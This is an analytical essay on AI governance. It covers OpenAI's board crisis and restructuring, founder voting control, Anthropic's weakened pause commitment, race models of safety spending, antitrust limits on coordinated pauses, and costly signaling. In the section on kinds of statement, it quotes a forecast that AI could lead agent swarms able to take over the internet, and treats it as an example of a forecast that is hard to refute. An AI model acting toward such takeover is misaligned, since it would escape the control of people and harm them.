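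### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI's directors had much clearer authority in November 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have now. A nonprofit controlled the whole company, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman.

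When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, nobody showed that they lacked the power to do so. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest investor and supplied its computing power. The dismissal also put at risk a deal in which many employees had been about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

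The directors had the power to fire Altman, but the employees and Microsoft controlled most of what OpenAI needed to operate. The directors could have kept to their decision and let the staff leave. But the same people might then have built the same models inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say, and that could have defeated the purpose of the directors' power.

The directors also weakened their position by never giving employees a detailed explanation, so staff had little reason to side with the board against a popular chief executive who had made many of them rich. A board with a documented case and a successor the staff respected might have won. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety, so the dispute was not simply a contest between the mission and money. The new board concluded that Altman and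 Brockman were the right people to lead the company.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner had an interest in defending her vote. But if she is right about the ChatGPT release, the directors responsible for OpenAI's mission learned about its most important product at the same time as the public.

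### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, reviewed the plan. They could do so because OpenAI had begun as a charity, and a state's attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose on behalf of the people it is meant to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

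In October 2025 OpenAI compromised by turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the two.

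At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The board-level safety committee can overrule that decision and halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, though he can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. OpenAI's documents, unlike Anthropic's, name a body outside management that can stop a particular release.

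In a dispute over Altman's own position, the company's board can dismiss him, and the foundation can replace that board if it won't. But many of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this check. A foundation director who thought the company's board had been too lenient might be judging a decision they had helped make. The two states required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors not sit on the company's board. Kolter was one, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second when the foundation appointed him in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano may observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

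The foundation could also give up its control, because the California agreement lets its directors decide whether to part with the special shares they use to appoint the company's board. They would have to give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a weakening of those shares' rights. The attorney general would have no automatic veto, but could then hire experts at the foundation's expense and, in a dispute, go to court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't cancel the agreement without California's consent, but it could ask for changes. A critic told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so after struggling to sell shares at a good price.

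OpenAI dropped safety from the mission statement in its tax filings, but under these terms the change has less legal effect than it appears to. OpenAI agreed to keep the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including "safe development and distribution". OpenAI would need the foundation's approval to change the company's version. But the mission is still so broad that a director could sincerely conclude that releasing a risky model sooner would benefit humanity. A duty to consider only the mission rules out arguments about the share price, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

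Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He claimed that its leaders had broken the promises they made when they took his money. OpenAI replied that Musk had once supported a for-profit structure and wanted control of it, and that he was now trying to slow down a competitor. Musk owned xAI, a rival company, so both sides had reasons beyond the mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. As of November 2026 the lawsuit had not undone it, and the foundation still controlled the company, with Altman running it. Musk, acting alone as a donor, did not get the written commitments that the attorneys general obtained.

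### Founders' votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He owns much less than half of the company, but his shares carry extra votes. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them at the next election even if every other shareholder voted against him. If he decides to release a dangerous model, only people outside Meta, such as regulators or a court, can overrule him.

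Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes, so they can remove the board if they agree. This puts them above the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to Pichai. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. The head of an AI unit inside a larger company is easy to overrule, but the person who can do so is also responsible for the parent company's profits.

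xAI is in a similar position inside SpaceX, except that Musk is the chief executive of the parent and has shares with extra votes there too. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The change drew no public notice for more than a year, which suggests that public benefit status is easy to give up if the controlling shareholder wants to.

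Investors have mostly accepted founder control. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That helps explain how Anthropic could sell shares that carry so little influence, but it isn't evidence that founders with control keep to a public mission.

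### Whether these structures protect a mission

Because of founder control and the trust, an investor who bought a large block of Anthropic's shares and demanded weaker safeguards could not take over the board. Anthropic wrote in its filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and someone who trusts them has good reason to like this arrangement. It offers much less protection if the founders lose interest in the mission or sincerely misjudge a risk.

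Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have stopped a release. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is slightly overstated, since its directors had tried to remove the chief executive, but their failure supports his argument more than it weakens it. However, executives may drop a plan because they expect directors to refuse, and outsiders would never hear about it. The lack of public vetoes is therefore consistent with either a weak board or a strong one with cautious executives.

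Directors and trustees are part-time, and they learn about a model mostly from the people who want to release it. OpenAI has agreed to give Kolter whatever its directors regularly see, but management prepares much of that material. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers even provide the annual training on directors' separate duties to the foundation. Trustees could rely less on management if they had their own technical staff or regular private meetings with the safety team and the embedded assessors.

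The trustees' expertise matters for the same reason. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the four trustees' careers are consistent with that. They are well qualified to notice a conflict of interest or a threat to national security, but would find it harder to tell whether an alignment test was any good. At OpenAI, Kolter, a machine learning professor, and Christiano are better placed to judge such tests, though they need the support of colleagues who also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, considers OpenAI's 2025 settlement stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

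Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, so they have no such temptation. Anthropic (2026) presents this independence as part of what makes the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But if the trustees acted against a chief executive whom the staff supported, they would face the same obstacle as OpenAI's old board. Amazon and Google's Class N shares carry no votes, but the two companies supply much of Anthropic's computing power, as Microsoft did for OpenAI in 2023. The founders would still hold their 50.1%, and the employees have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did. A dismissal would probably succeed only if the trustees convinced much of the staff that it was necessary.

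Anthropic has also kept some influence over who becomes a director. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust still has the final say over its own four seats, but Amodei now helps run the process for choosing the people who supervise the chief executive, her brother. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance, but said in its filing that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility".

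In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The trustees contribute a closing commentary to the report, which Anthropic plans to publish every year, so they could regularly use it to describe a decision they opposed and what happened next. Outsiders would learn more about the trust's power from one such account than from the share classes.

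## How competition changes what a company will promise

A board that can delay a model still has to consider what other developers will do. If a competitor releases a similar model a month later, the delay may lose the company customers without protecting anyone. Many safety promises therefore depend on how competitors behave, and Anthropic now writes that condition into its policy.

### A race in which caution costs speed

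*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

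Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, both know this, and e is 1. If both choose complete safety, A wins with a score of −0.2 against B's −0.4. But B can overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which gives B almost an 80% chance of success instead of none. A then cuts its own safety to get back in front, and B responds with another cut. This continues until A wins with its safety down to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. B stops there because it could catch up only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain.

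When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. If A leads by 0.2, halving e from 1 to 0.5 would double A's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, because B would have less to gain by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1.

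| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, greater hostility between teams raises the danger, and more rivals usually do too. The danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high µ) and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win. The finding about information applies only to capabilities, so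 it does not justify hiding the results of safety tests.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the first team to finish gets everything, every precaution slows a team down, no customer or regulator punishes a careless team before a disaster, and the teams make no binding agreements. In reality, several companies sell similar AI models at once, and some safety work makes a model easier to sell. The percentages are therefore not estimates of actual danger, but the results do show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

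### When accidents cost the seller money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a different part of the market and finds that competition can make products safer. In the paper's economic model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. A bad answer, such as unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, loses the agency money or damages its reputation. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The agencies then decide how much to spend on further training, and finally compete for customers.

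Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer errors has lower costs and can take business from the others, and it ignores their losses when it sets its safety budget. However, stronger competition also lowers every agency's profits, which can reduce total safety spending.

The provider may spend too little on training, because training improves the model for every agency but the provider collects only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose extra training would cost $4 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. The training is worth doing, since it would save the agencies $10 million in total. But if the provider can bargain for only 30% of those savings, it would earn $3 million and lose $1 million. The agencies would be willing to cover that loss together, but each negotiates its own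 fee, so nobody arranges it. Tsoy also found that the provider invests more when it charges flat fees than when it charges per token.

A regulator has several ways to raise spending on safety in this model:

| Option | Effect on safety spending | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the agencies' products | Rises if the minimum is above what they would have chosen | Agencies may stop using the model if the rule is too strict |
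| Minimum safety level for the provider's model | Rises or stays the same | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if they go to whoever is doing the extra training | Public money |

Tsoy's analysis of these effects assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also concentrates on a market with a single provider, so it cannot show how Anthropic and OpenAI affect each other. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces discipline companies much less for accidents that harm people other than their customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that safety research is expensive at the start and that competitors benefit from the results, which gives companies another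 reason to underfund it.

Frontier developers are in a race, but they also compete in an ordinary market where errors drive customers away. Competition should therefore put the most pressure on promises to delay a model because it might cause a rare disaster, and much less on promises about reliability.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

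Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but protection against theft of its models by the most capable governments became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

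The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that it had always contained an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version of the policy, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had still let people think its promise was binding.

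In version 3.0, Anthropic's promises depend on its position relative to its competitors. "Highly capable" here means able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead has gone |
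| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The first of these promises resembles the race model, in which a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. A close race with a careless rival is probably the most dangerous of the four situations, and the remaining check there is procedural. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trustees have no such direct say in ordinary releases. Anthropic revised the policy three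 more times by the end of May.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found the danger thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest protections. The central reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do useful safety research. An executive told Time, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

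The race model supports only part of this argument. Suppose team A binds itself to complete safety. Team B can then win with its safety just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is about 20%, compared with 80% when both teams race. A loses, but everyone is safer because B no longer has to take as much risk. A's owners therefore have good reason not to make such a promise, but the model doesn't show that the promise would be bad for the world. Anthropic's conclusion also requires either that its rivals would be careless even without pressure from Anthropic, or that the world would lose a great deal if Anthropic's safety research fell behind.

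Both may be true, but any developer could believe the same about itself. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each laboratory may think it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it required a large sacrifice. OpenAI's pauses later that year showed that a developer can stop some of its work for a week or two even if its competitors don't, but not that it could do so for long.

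### The critics' case

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to go on making a promise it would not keep. The old policy had also rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that a model had passed a danger threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously, and a report in which it calls the risk too high but justifies a release will not have the same effect.

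They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. These would have been a small burden. Although competition explains why Anthropic won't promise to stop unless its competitors do too, it doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't made these smaller commitments.

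Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now disregard such promises from AI laboratories. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as chatbots' everyday errors.

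On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*, the organisers' newsletter, that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

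The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the February change and explained it at length. Some evidence also supports the charge of racing, including METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply. Whether that makes the company reckless depends on whether it is better to have careful developers at the frontier, an old dispute that the statement does not settle.

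The breadth of the coalition is impressive but hard to interpret. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that it included AI safety researchers, supporters of open-source AI and people who want AI built as fast as possible. These groups are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do. Some signatories run AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition shared a fear of a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Their objection is as much to Anthropic's power as to its safety measures.

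Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes its reply that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to the Responsible Scaling Policy itself. This is a reasonable defence of its present safeguards, but it doesn't address the objection that Anthropic now promises less about what it will do when its models become more dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes Coxon as saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".

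### Whether good practice spreads

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards and one firm's good practice becomes the norm. There is decent evidence that part of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. Some developers also introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks when they began requiring developers to publish their own.

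Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit for the other companies' frameworks, because it published first and they copied much of its framework's structure. Timing alone can't establish how much, since governments were pressing all the companies to manage these risks and the others might have written frameworks anyway.

Companies have been less likely to keep their more burdensome commitments. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and its plan to reach stronger security unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report on a wider retreat, including by companies that had once broadly prohibited military work and now sought it. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among these companies. Mistral, a French developer, objected that the report penalised companies that publish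 their models' weights, even though their customers can add their own safety controls.

Developers copied one another in publishing documents and filtering dangerous requests, which a company can do without delaying a release. They have been much less willing to keep promises that could stop a release, roughly as the two economic models would predict. A race to the top can also reverse, because a company that copied Anthropic's promise to pause now has an easy excuse to drop it. Williams and Freund feared that others would do so without adding the risk reports and public goals that Anthropic offered in exchange. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards encourages stronger protections, but only when the cost is similar.

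### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

If no company can slow down alone without falling too far behind, they could all agree to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by breaking the agreement. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused, and none could be confident that the others would.

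By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted the government to help slow AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports on the first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition for that help. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The joint slowdown that Anthropic had proposed in June would need several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and a way to check that they had. Someone would also have to decide when the pause starts and ends.

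Competition law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to limit output. A joint promise not to develop or release new models looks very much like such an agreement.

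Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and states could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

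This threat is now real. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Later that month, a new lawsuit accused four developers of already coordinating to slow AI down and harming their paying subscribers by doing so, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't prove there was any such agreement, but it gives company lawyers a strong reason for caution.

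### Which agreements may be lawful

The legal risk depends heavily on how the companies arrange a pause. The table follows Felstead's analysis, which draws on designs by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can still stop another's work |
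| Developers agree directly to pause together | High, because a court may treat it as an agreement to limit output |
| A law requires all developers to stop when a model passes a danger threshold | Very little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Without a new law, the arrangements that carry the least legal risk are also the easiest to abandon. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

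AI companies already cooperate in less ambitious ways. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, fund safety research and share some information through it. Companies could also test each other's models, report accidents to each other or pool computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage such work on unreleased models, where finding a problem early would help most.

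AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the companies' sincerity because they wanted stricter safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The two requests are consistent, since a legal duty to stop and permission to agree on stopping would address the same problem. But the suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to develop models more slowly could save billions on computing while keeping their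 customers and their lead.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they too propose a way to structure safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one said industries have long used safety as a cover for limiting competition. Many of them wanted clearer guidance instead. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026) describes an inquiry into replacing them.

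Without waiting for new guidelines, companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Requesting a letter would commit the companies to a detailed proposal, including what triggers a pause and who checks it. Regulators could judge such a proposal more easily than a general appeal for permission to slow down.

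## When a company's statement is evidence

When AI companies ask permission to slow down together, regulators have to decide whether to believe the reasons they give. A statement is evidence for a claim when the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. How much less likely depends mainly on the kind of statement and the consequences of lying.

### Five kinds of statement

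Descriptions, promises, forecasts, opinions and denials fail in different ways, so it helps to ask what would show a statement to be false.

| Kind | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Description | OpenAI's report that GPT-5 scored 0.052 on its sycophancy test | The test records, or a repeat of the test |
| Promise | OpenAI's offer of 20% of its computing power to Superalignment | The deadline passes and the team has received less |
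| Forecast | Dario Amodei's September 2026 warning that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Good tests in September 2027 find that AI cannot do this |
| Opinion | Anthropic's view that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" | The speaker doesn't believe it, or the facts behind it are wrong |
| Denial | OpenAI's "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" | Evidence that it did, in the ordinary sense of the word |

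A promise is neither true nor false when a company makes it, but it is insincere if nobody intends to keep it. A denial often addresses only part of the accusation. OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team, but it did not deny the more serious charge that it had spread the team's work around the company.

The wording of a forecast can make it almost impossible to refute. Amodei's warning, as reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), uses "could" twice. If September 2027 comes and nobody has seen a swarm led by AI, he can reply that AI could have led one. That reply is much harder to make when a forecast names an event, a date and a probability.

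Many sentences mix these kinds. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The statement is worded as a promise, but it depends on Anthropic's own opinion. To show that the company had broken it, someone would need evidence that its leaders went ahead without the confidence they claimed to have.

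### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from its speaker and carries no penalty if it proves false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey. In their model, one person knows a fact and sends a message about it to another, who then acts. The two want similar but not identical outcomes.

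Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A customer wants to rely on the model as much as its safety warrants, while the developer always wants the customer to rely on it by 0.1 more. The developer can't credibly report the exact number, because the developer would add a little, the customer would learn to subtract that amount, and the developer would then add more.

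A rougher message can still be honest. With these numbers, the developer can credibly report only whether safety is below or above 0.3. The customer assumes safety is in the middle of the reported range, and so relies on the model at 0.15 after hearing "below" and at 0.65 after hearing "above". A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants the customer to rely on it at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing from either message over the other. If its model is safer or less safe than 0.3, the developer strictly prefers the true message.

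If the developer wanted at least 0.25 more reliance than the facts justify, its messages would carry no information. Cheap talk therefore deserves the most trust when the two sides want nearly the same thing. A developer that tells a bank its model is unreliable at arithmetic is probably right, because a bank that was misled would soon find out and leave. The same developer's assurance that its next model won't help terrorists deserves less trust, because most of the people endangered if it were false are not customers.

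The model covers a single conversation. Over several years, a company with a reputation to lose has more reason to be accurate, but only about things that people eventually check.

### Why cost makes a statement more believable

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how someone can prove a quality that others cannot see. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1. A course costs able workers 0.75 and less able workers 1.5, because they find it harder. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has taken the course and 1 to everyone else, able workers are better off taking it, since 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 is more than 1, and less able workers are better off skipping it, since 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 is less than 1. Employers can therefore tell the workers apart, even if the course teaches nothing.

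The signal works because its cost differs between the two groups. If everyone could take the course for 0.75, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it. A costly signal is therefore an act or statement that costs a company much more if it lacks the claimed intention than if it has it. Spending $100 billion on chips doesn't show that a developer is careful, because reckless developers do it too.

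Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They used four kinds of cost from international relations research, all set out in Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The kinds differ in when the company incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the size of that cost.

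A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model before release. The company suffers only if it breaks the commitment and people object. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was such a commitment. Anthropic lost some outsiders' trust when it dropped the promise in February 2026, but investors still gave it $65 billion three months later, so the damage was evidently bearable.

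A company can't recover sunk costs, whatever it does next. CSET gives the example of large investments in facilities for testing AI. Such a facility is a weak signal if it also helps the company fix bugs in its products, because a developer with no interest in safety would then build it too.

Installment costs are those a company keeps paying in the future. Examples are continuing verification of its systems, accounting tools that track the use of chips in its data centres, and OpenAI's monitoring of its research models. The company can quietly stop paying, so outsiders have to keep checking. Imbrie and his colleagues also put Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 in this group, because the company gave up revenue it might have earned later. Sam Altman complained to Toner about the comparison, which favoured Anthropic over OpenAI.

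A company pays reducible costs up front but can earn them back by following through. One of CSET's examples is investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. A developer might spend $50 million on interpretability and recover it by selling to hospitals that need to check how a model reached its answer. A developer that only wanted publicity would not do the later work, so it would lose the money.

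### An invented example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In an invented example, 30 of 100 AI firms are truly committed to safety. A safety pledge is easy to make, so 90% of the committed firms and 80% of the others make one. But 60% of the committed firms and 10% of the others do something costly, such as delaying a profitable model.

| Invented example | Committed firms | Uncommitted firms | Chance that such a firm is committed |
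|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Makes the pledge | 27 | 56 | 33% |
| Makes no pledge | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| Takes the costly act | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Doesn't take it | 12 | 63 | 16% |

The pledge raises the estimated chance that a firm is committed from 30% to only about 33%, because 27 of the 83 firms that make it are committed. The costly act raises it to 72%, because 18 of the 25 firms that take it are committed. A missing pledge is more informative than a pledge. When nearly all firms promise to test for dangerous capabilities, there is reason to suspect the few that won't.

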